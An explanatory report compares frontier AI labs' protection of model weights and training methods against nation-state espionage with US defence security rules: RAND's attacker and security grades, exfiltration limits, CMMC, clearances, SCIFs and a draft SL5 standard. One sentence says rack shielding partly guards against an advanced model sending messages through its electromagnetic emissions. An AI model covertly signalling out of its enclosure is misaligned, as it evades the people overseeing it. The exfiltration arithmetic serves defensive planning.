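# Can frontier AI labs defend against nation-state espionage? Lab security and government security standards compared

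## What an AI lab has to protect, and how attackers and defences are graded

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that develop the most capable AI models. They hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want, and security specialists disagree about whether a private company can keep those secrets from a determined state. Much of the disagreement arises because specialists have different secrets and attackers in mind, so this section begins by defining both.

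### Model weights

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers combine. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, using enormous amounts of text, until the model makes good predictions. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with those files, the architecture and enough computers can run the model.

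Most of the vocabulary for protecting those files comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND concentrated on weights because they embody the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those figures are now old, but the gap between training and running costs makes theft attractive, because a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to infer it from their structure. A stolen copy runs without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot recover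 it. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

A lab keeps several copies of its model weights. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, the public service that answers customers over the internet, and installations on a customer's premises. Good practice is to keep all the copies on servers in data centres, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected labs to scale this back.

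Some developers give their weights away. The French company Mistral put the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 model online in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). (A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights.) Guarding a copy of published weights is pointless, so the security problem concerns models whose owners want to keep them closed.

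### Algorithmic insights

The other secret a lab has to protect is its know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. The definition excludes weights, raw data, computing power and anything already public. It includes discoveries about training, such as a better network design, a way of cleaning data at scale, or a scaling law (a rule that predicts how much a model improves as it grows). It also includes methods applied after the main training run, often cheaply, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model towards more useful ones. Finally, it includes techniques that make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.

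According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Better methods such as these alone therefore reduced the computing power needed nearly threefold each year. For a country short of advanced chips, a rival's methods are a partial substitute for hardware.

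Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical adversary who learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary would have had no model to run, but its advantage would have compounded with each generation of models. An insight is of little use, however, without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks before others find them independently or something better comes along.

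Insights are also much harder to locate than weights. They are found in code on developers' machines, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's heads, and a single training recipe can exist in all these places at once. Stolen weights can also reveal some insights, because the file carries traces of the methods that produced it.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by what it calls operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale for insights.

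| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, or hackers who attack at random | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, legitimate access |
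| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The grades describe operations rather than actors, so one intelligence service can appear at both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of targets that such a state wants most. Whether China could steal a model therefore depends on whether Beijing would treat it as one target among a hundred or as a national priority. In RAND's figures, an OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and a hundred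 times as much money.

The budget column, if anything, makes states look weaker than they are, because it counts spending on the specific operation but not what the state has already built. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, may cost a criminal gang a large part of its budget. An agency that keeps a stock of them for many operations pays far less to use one more. For this reason, RAND warns against estimating safety from the market price of an attack.

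OC3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal or leak. An insider may have no money or hacking skill, but RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Insiders remain a threat at higher levels of the scale. RAND's list of ways to reach weights includes bribing employees, extorting them and placing candidates in jobs, and a state has more means of doing each than a gang has.

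### Five grades of defence

Each attacker grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

The lower levels use measures familiar to any corporate security team. SL1 means access controls, regular software updates and multifactor login. SL2 mostly means applying standard practices everywhere. At SL3, the lab must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day. RAND therefore asks for an insider threat programme, tight limits on who can access the weights, and interfaces that let researchers use the weights but not copy them. At SL4, the lab enforces its most critical protections in hardware instead of relying on software, and has a security team of about 100 people or more.

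SL5 adds an air gap, the physical separation of a network from every outside network, at least for training and for research that needs the weights directly. Public services cannot run behind an air gap, so RAND proposes specialised tamper-proof hardware for them, though this hardware did not exist when RAND wrote its report. An air gap is a strong barrier, but RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

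RAND doubles the number of independent security layers it asks for at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the defender believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. The number doubles because of zero-days, or unknown flaws. One zero-day can defeat one layer, and an attacker with a large stock of them may defeat several layers in a single operation.

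RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, but SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The SL5 wording is weaker because it replaces "likely" with "plausibly" and describes what someone could claim about the system rather than what the system can do. "State-proof security" is a convenient short name for SL5, but it overstates RAND's definition. RAND also judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

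SL4 also covers only "most standard operations" by leading states. If a defence stopped nine attempts in ten, for example, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 65 per cent. A lab that several capable services attack year after year needs to stop far more than "most" attempts.

### How much weight the scales can bear

The grades rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (its concluding chapter says 31): six government information security specialists, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. It also searched the literature and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use,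 if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported that it had been used secretly.

The experts then rated each vector's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. The scores helped determine the security level at which each defence starts. If an attack first becomes feasible at OC4, the defence against it starts at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are feasible for states but probably not for less capable attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight.

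This method is sensible when most of the relevant facts are secret, but it works better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that the scores understate the threat, because many national security experts told it that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The assessments of defences may also be biased, because nearly half of the interviewees worked for the companies that would have to pay for the measures, though they were also the people who knew the systems best.

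RAND says its benchmarks, the lists of measures for each level, are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs, calls them "preliminary" in its own summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. So when a lab or a critic says that a system is "at SL3", they are estimating which attackers it would probably stop, not reporting the result of an audit against an official rulebook, and two competent assessors could reach different levels for the same lab.

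### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights and not ideas

Model weights are large, which helps the defender because they take time to steal. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the staff go home. If the lab limits the connection to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 185 days, which gives defenders far more time to notice.

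Real files can be smaller than this arithmetic suggests. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a 1.56-terabyte download, a little over half a byte per parameter (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A thief can also shrink a file by keeping only four bits of each number. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will do this, since four-bit versions still perform decently. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one task (Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its trillion, Stanciuc reports), and RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to treat the effective size as at most a tenth of the file's size in memory.

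RAND proposes limits on outgoing data based on the size of the weights file. For SL3 it suggests, as one option, a secure server on which researchers can run any code but which returns less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Its example is an output of 400 kilobytes an hour. (RAND gives this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 110 bytes per second.) For SL4 it recommends capping all continuous outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights, at a level such as 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, and enforcing the cap in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more. The table applies these limits to the 2-terabyte model and to two forms an algorithmic insight might take, a sentence of 200 characters and 50,000 lines of code at 40 characters each.

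| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) | 50,000 lines of code (2 MB) | One sentence (200 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Under a second | Under a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 16 seconds | Under a second |
| SL4 cap, 5% a year (100 GB) | 20 years | 5 years | About 11 minutes | Under a second |
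| SL3 example, 400 KB an hour | About 570 years | About 140 years | 5 hours | About 2 seconds |

Security engineers like this defence because, as the first two columns show, it does not depend on catching the intruder or even on knowing that there is one. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary "egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. These controls limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. The company aims to lower the limits until a theft would probably be detected before it finished, even if the attacker had broken deep into its systems.

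For the example model, the SL4 cap on output allows about 3 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of plain text. That might be enough for a small group of researchers, but a data centre that answers millions of customers would exceed it many times over. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly free, while others called them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket, so RAND's SL4 benchmark also bans phones, laptops and storage devices from the area around the machines.

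At SL5, RAND also caps the data leaving the isolated network, by any means, at 50 gigabytes a month. Under that cap alone, a four-bit copy of the example model could leave in ten months. The protection comes mainly from the rules that several people must review and approve each transfer and that transfers should be rare.

All of this depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that legitimate work has to send across the security boundary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft from a cross-industry task force that is trying to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements. It proposes keeping weights in sealed enclaves inside an air-gapped network and capping each enclave's outgoing data in hardware. According to the draft, the cap works only under this size condition, and otherwise the lab needs other controls.

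An algorithmic insight never meets that condition. The right-hand columns of the table show that even a large one, a whole training pipeline, could be sent out within a working day under the strictest limit. Any limit that still lets researchers read their own results would also let through an insight short enough to fit in a sentence. Participants in the 2025 workshop behind the later RAND report pointed out that some of the most valuable ideas in the field could leak without a network, through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their own five levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, on compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that each person and each system can reach only the part they need.

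## What governments require where defence secrets are handled

Long before AI labs had to protect their training methods, governments had to protect secrets short enough to state in a sentence, such as an agent's name or a radar's range. Like training methods, these secrets are easy to carry out of a building. The United States protects them with tiers of rules, and the tier a company must meet depends on the information it handles. The lower tiers cover sensitive but unclassified information and consist mostly of computer security requirements. The higher tiers cover classified information and add rules about a company's owners, staff and buildings.

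Suppose a frontier lab has found a way to train models with half the usual computing power. An engineer has described the method in a 12-page document, and a colleague who is a Canadian citizen wants to read it. If the lab did the research with its own money and for its own purposes, none of the rules on the ladder apply, even if a foreign state badly wants the method. The rules cover information that the government holds, or that a company creates or holds on the government's behalf. Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classification, has a similar limit. This example therefore assumes that the lab did the work under a defence contract.

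### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Technical drawings of military equipment are a typical example. The main standard for companies that hold CUI is Special Publication (SP) 800-171, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has issued Revision 3, but the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, still holds contractors to the 110 requirements of Revision 2.

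Under these requirements, a company must, for example, limit access to authorised users, screen people before giving them access, use multifactor login, keep logs and encrypt the information in transit. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, makes these measures compulsory for defence contractors and requires them to report a cyber incident within 72 hours.

Much of this resembles what RAND expects at SL1 and SL2. According to I-Connect007's *NIST Offers Tools to Help Defend Against State-Sponsored Hackers*, NIST did not design SP 800-171 to stop an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled, well-funded attacker who keeps coming back, often on behalf of a state.

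At this level, the lab can keep the 12-page document on its ordinary network if that network meets the requirements, or it can set up a separate network for CUI so that the rules don't apply to the rest of the company. The separate network is cheaper, but it works only if the method stays there. If someone pastes the key paragraph into the company chat, the chat system needs the same protection. To see the document, the Canadian researcher must be screened, have an account and need the document for her work. Her citizenship matters only if the agency has marked the document as closed to foreigners.

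### Extra requirements against state attackers

NIST's supplement SP 800-172 covers CUI that advanced attackers are likely to target because it belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. The current version, Pillitteri and Ross's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Revision 3, 13 May 2026), replaced one from February 2021.

In the public draft of the same title, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) define the attacker as a group with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities by digital, physical and deceptive means. The group pursues its aims over a long period, tries to avoid detection and adapts to the defence. Because the definition does not specify a headcount or budget, it covers both routine state operations (OC4 on RAND's scale) and top-priority ones (OC5), which RAND thinks need very different defences.

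The supplement combines three strategies. A penetration-resistant architecture makes it hard to get in and stay in. Damage-limiting operations help the company find an intruder and restrict what the intruder can reach. Cyber resiliency keeps the work going during an attack and speeds up recovery. The supplement includes the second and third because, as Ross and Pillitteri concede, such attackers may get through "despite the best safeguards implemented by organizations".

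The individual measures go well beyond SP 800-171. A company may have to require two people to approve a sensitive operation, keep stored data in isolated enclaves, or periodically rebuild its systems from a known clean state, which can remove an intruder the company never noticed. It may also have to plant decoys. For example, a lab could store a false training recipe beside the real one to expose anyone who opened it.

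Contractors have to meet these requirements only if a federal agency selects them and writes them into a contract, and NIST does not expect agencies to select them all. Some requirements also leave details to be filled in. For example, the dual authorisation requirement calls for two people to approve certain commands and actions, but the agency has to specify which ones, or the contractor must if the agency does not. Two labs could therefore both comply even if one required a second approval for every copy of the training document and the other only for deleting backups.

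### Who checks, and what a pass is worth

The department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors do what these publications require. It has three levels. Level 1 covers federal contract information, which is non-public information that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Its 15 basic measures would deter only opportunistic attackers. Level 3 is for contractors that need protection against advanced persistent threats, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025).

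| Level | Information | Requirements | Check as planned | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | By the company itself, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 from SP 800-171 | By a private assessor in applicable contracts, from November 2026 | By the company itself, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that advanced attackers are likely to target | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | By the Pentagon's own assessors, generally from November 2027 | None under the scheme |

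The last column differs from the plan because the department stopped the rollout partway. Self-assessment began on 10 November 2025, and in spring 2026 another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), was still telling clients to prepare for outside assessors that November. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending the second phase. It said the scheme's "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work, and gave a task force 60 days to review it. A companion memo told officials to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Companies must still protect the information, and the department still carries out some assessments itself.

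In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Rishikof (2026) argued in *Rulemaking by Memo* that the suspension may not survive a legal challenge, because the department used a memo to suspend the core of its supply-chain security.

As DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reported, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, explained the thinking at a conference in September: "Compliance doesn't equal security." An assessment describes one moment, while the threat keeps changing. Compliance also means only that an assessor found the required measures in place, which doesn't guarantee that they will stop a particular attacker. A company could meet all 110 requirements and still lose a document to a zero-day, or to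 an employee whom a foreign service has recruited. Level 2 also lets a company hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it closes certain gaps.

But the private assessors asked how the department would prove that contractors follow the rules without them, and Davies acknowledged that this was a fair objection. An audit can show whether the basic measures exist, though not whether they would stop a spy. Without one, the department mostly has to take the contractor's word. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that companies doubted their own self-assessment scores just as those scores reached a record high.

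### Clearing a company and its staff

If the government classified the training method, Executive Order 13526 would set the level by how much harm disclosure would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. RAND's levels depend on the strength of the attacker instead, so the two scales do not correspond. A Top Secret label is no evidence that a given system would withstand an OC5 operation.

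The rulebook for companies is the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). It was a manual for decades, until the department made it a regulation, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, effective 24 February 2021. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks compliance. Jones writes in *NISPOM in 2026* that since the change the agency has measured companies against "a rule you meet or violate".

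Before a company can see anything classified, it needs a facility clearance, which the rule calls an entity eligibility determination. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company because it needs access for a contract; the company cannot apply on its own. Under section 117.9 of the rule, the company must then identify a senior management official and appoint a facility security officer and a senior official for its insider threat programme. The last two must be US citizens. The government investigates all three, along with any other key managers whose clearance it considers necessary.

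It also looks at who owns the company, because a foreign owner could use its influence to reach classified information or interfere with the contract. Foreign ownership does not rule a company out, but the company has to neutralise the owner's influence. Under a special security agreement, for example, the foreign owner is still represented on the board, while cleared American directors oversee security. This may not be enough for the most sensitive material. ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, lists three kinds for which access also needs the consent of the agency that controls them: nuclear weapons data, communications security material and sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources and methods.

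The Canadian researcher probably can't read the document, because the government reserves personnel clearances for US citizens. A non-citizen with rare and necessary expertise can sometimes get a limited authorisation, but not for Top Secret material. If the lab asks an American colleague to read the document instead, he fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about his relatives, travel, debts, drug use and much else. Investigators check his answers, and an official decides whether anything in them could make him unreliable or open to pressure. He must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and he may read the document only if his work requires it, a condition called need to know.

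Scrutiny continues after an employee gets a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people only every several years. Under continuous vetting, it also runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, so an arrest or a sudden debt can come to light much sooner. Cleared employees must keep reporting foreign contacts and foreign travel, as the law firm Wiley noted in *DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*.

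These requirements are meant to stop an intelligence service from recruiting, blackmailing or planting an employee, while most of SP 800-171 addresses other kinds of attack. The state can search for signs of this in records that a private employer has no right to see.

### Rooms that keep in sound and radio signals

Sensitive compartmented information must also stay inside special rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Intelligence Community Directive 705, in force since May 2010, and its technical standards govern how to build and run them. A government official must accredit each room before anyone uses it.

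Thiergart and colleagues summarise the main requirements for rooms where defence secrets are handled in their SL5 draft. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the room holds material outside approved safes, or within 15 minutes if the material is locked away.

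Electronic equipment can leak information even when nobody connects to it, because cables, screens and circuits give off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the data they carry. Some of these signals can travel along power lines. The countermeasures, code-named TEMPEST, include metal shielding around the room and filters on its power supply. They are meant to stop an attacker with sophisticated equipment close to the building, usually a state.

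The American colleague leaves his phone outside and reads the 12 pages on a wired computer. He can discuss them with other cleared people in the room, but not in the cafeteria. Participants in the workshop behind RAND's report on insights worried about leaks through an overheard call or a conversation at a party, and this rule directly addresses that risk. He still remembers the method when he goes home, so the government relies on the vetting, the nondisclosure agreement and the threat of prison to keep him from revealing it.

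### Special access programmes

For the strictest protection, the government can put the method in a special access programme. Only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence, can create one, and only if they find that the threat is exceptional and the normal rules are not enough. Even people with a Top Secret clearance must be approved by name, and some programmes also require a polygraph test. The government does not publicly acknowledge that certain programmes exist. The sponsoring department may also use its own security officers, instead of the usual agency, to inspect the contractor, which limits how many outsiders know about the programme.

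The lab might now have to split the document. One team would learn how to prepare the training data, another how to adjust the weights, and perhaps a dozen people would see the whole. RAND bases its levels for algorithmic insights on this kind of compartmentalisation. It limits what someone who passed every check can give away if an enemy has already recruited them. However, it also means that fewer colleagues can spot a mistake in the method or combine it with an idea of their own.

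### Adapting the rules to an AI data centre

None of these rules was written for frontier labs, and a lab that works for itself cannot use some of them because it cannot give its staff government clearances or ask an intelligence agency to accredit its rooms. The SL5 Standard for AI Security is an attempt to approximate such protections by private means. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, was written by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a sixth person listed only as Guy. They belong to a non-profit task force, founded a year earlier, with about 100 technical members. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed does not imply endorsement.

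The draft is an overlay that reproduces existing controls and adds instructions for a particular use. The controls come from NIST's SP 800-53, the large catalogue for federal systems from which NIST also derived SP 800-171 and SP 800-172. A lab that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add. The full standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that handle information up to Secret, but the mapping between them does not exist yet.

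Version 0.1 contains 43 controls, including enhancements, in 10 families:

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Air-gapped network with capped output from the weight enclaves |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Physical inspection of critical hardware |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into chip contracts |
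| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Two people to authorise critical operations |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double-doored entrances that stop one person following another |
| Personnel security | 3 | Vetting in five tiers |
| Configuration management | 1 | A list of permitted programs, with all others blocked |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
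| Program management | 1 | An insider threat programme |

Fourteen of the 43 concern suppliers and purchases. Ten of those mostly refer to an existing NIST guide on supply chains, so most of the new ideas are elsewhere, especially in the proposals for chips. An AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs large models, normally trusts the computer that hosts it. The draft calls for accelerators that keep their own keys and block the host from reading their memory, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker controls the host. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host's processor for part of this isolation, and the threat models for commercial chips leave out physical attacks.

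In places the draft is stricter than the SCIF rules. The SCIF rules require armoured or alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted data between buildings, whereas the draft requires them for all traffic from the weight enclaves. The draft also calls for shielded racks for the machines that process the most sensitive models. These racks weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might learn to send messages through its electromagnetic emissions.

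The draft also covers attacks that come in through training data, which there was little reason to address in the older rules. Outside data stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so for now this control is partly a commitment to fund research.

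The task force does not ask labs to operate at SL5 today, but it wants them to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and people, which need early preparation. Shielding a finished building takes much longer than changing a software setting, and a chip designer has to include security features before the design goes to the factory. Vetting also needs trained investigators and established procedures before the first employee can go through it. The task force is mainly concerned with a lab that is close to automating AI research, when foreign states would have most to gain from theft.

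The lab's substitutes are weakest where they replace the government's own role. The lab's chief security officer accredits the secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies to CMMC, but here the attacker is far stronger. Instead of relying on clearances, the lab assigns each employee one of five sensitivity levels after they complete a private version of the SF-86. It can check the answers only against sources available to a private employer, and privacy laws in states such as California may restrict how closely it can monitor employees afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think that labs may need the government's help. A government contract could also give a lab access to stronger NSA-certified encryption devices.

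The draft protects research that could help an adversary build comparable models, so the 12-page document would count as a critical asset on a network built to this draft. It could stay outside the weight enclaves, but every terminal that can reach it would have to be in a secure room. Only employees at the top sensitivity level may enter such a room without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft describes that level as the one for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. Read literally, the draft would require a researcher who wants to look up a training method to have the same vetting as someone who guards the weights, or an escort while reading. A lab with hundreds of researchers would have to vet most of them at the top level or relax the rule.

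The Canadian researcher would at least have a chance, since the draft does not require US citizenship, though it also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard. The document might not get the full protection of the room, because the draft lets a lab choose which parts of the SCIF standard to apply, depending on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about theft of its methods.

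## The case for holding AI labs to defence-grade security now

The draft SL5 standard leaves each lab to decide whether and when to adopt it. Some former US officials and AI researchers think it is too risky for the country to wait for that decision. They want labs to start protecting their most valuable secrets now, about as strictly as defence contractors protect weapon designs.

Proponents argue that advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power, so foreign states will make stealing it a priority. The labs' current defences can stop criminals but not states. Better defences take years to build, so a lab that waits until the danger is plain will start too late. No company gains enough from such security to pay for it alone, so the government has to help the labs build it or compel them to.

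### Who makes the case

Much of the early evidence came from Gladstone AI, a small company that advises US agencies. The State Department commissioned a report from it in 2022, and Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people before publishing in March 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that lab staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks. They also relayed a story about a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared, though a spy service has little reason to publish what it steals.

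In their second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that one researcher's colleagues joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did. Insiders said that states regularly stole the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that he said managers knew about and left open for months. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed.

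The witnesses are anonymous, and the claim of regular theft doesn't specify which models were stolen, when or by whom. The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's work was one source among many. The OpenAI account is more useful because it is specific. It is evidence that a lab neglected known problems, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned these worries into an argument about national strategy. He had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. In June 2024 he published "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which says the labs are handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He means the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and of superintelligence, which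 would far exceed human abilities.

By December 2026, former senior officials were making the case too. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, called it "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) took Rosen's remark from a Financial Times report that also quoted Neuberger. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Neuberger sees a mismatch between the risks the labs talk about and what they spend on security.

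Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the labs. *After Mythos*, a memo she wrote with Covino, also proposes technical standards for high-security data centres and a voluntary partnership with the NSA. Neuberger goes further and calls for compulsion.

### Whether AI will decide national power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be "utterly decisive in international military competition". He argues that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a lab can run vast numbers of copies, and each generation will build the next one faster. A few months' lead could then become a decisive military advantage. A state that stole the automated researcher just before this acceleration began could start the same process, even if it had been far behind.

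He relies heavily on the history of the atomic bomb, but Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes a long contest in which resilience and risk management matter. If Jackson is right, a single theft is unlikely to settle the outcome.

But the case for better security doesn't depend on a single decisive moment, because the labs already hold some secrets of military value. Rosen and Covino point out that Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model's hacking abilities too dangerous for public release. In December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI labs had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption. A spy service that stole those methods might be able to read other countries' secrets until they changed their systems. Preparing every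 leading lab for an OC5 operation, though, is much harder to justify without something like Aschenbrenner's forecast.

Talk of an arms race can also bring the labs investment and government contracts, and it brings work to firms that advise on the threat. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) even recommends security spending as a government co-investment that would strengthen the leading labs financially.

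Advocates can answer that a claim may be true even if someone profits from it, and that they cite the race with China to demand restrictions the labs dislike. Labs often say they can't slow down for security because China would catch up. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that this was "an illusion", since China was already stealing what the labs developed. The objection is stronger against another of Gladstone's proposals, a national AI project that would help disrupt rival projects abroad. China would probably respond to such a project by racing harder and spying more.

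### Whether states will make theft a priority

Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". On RAND's scale, that would move labs from OC4 to OC5 targets. In 2024 he thought China was not yet giving AI that priority, which he called the "saving grace". His timetable was more gradual than his language suggests. He wanted labs to resist ordinary economic espionage immediately, which he thought private companies could probably manage, and to build defences against all-out state espionage with the government over the next couple of years.

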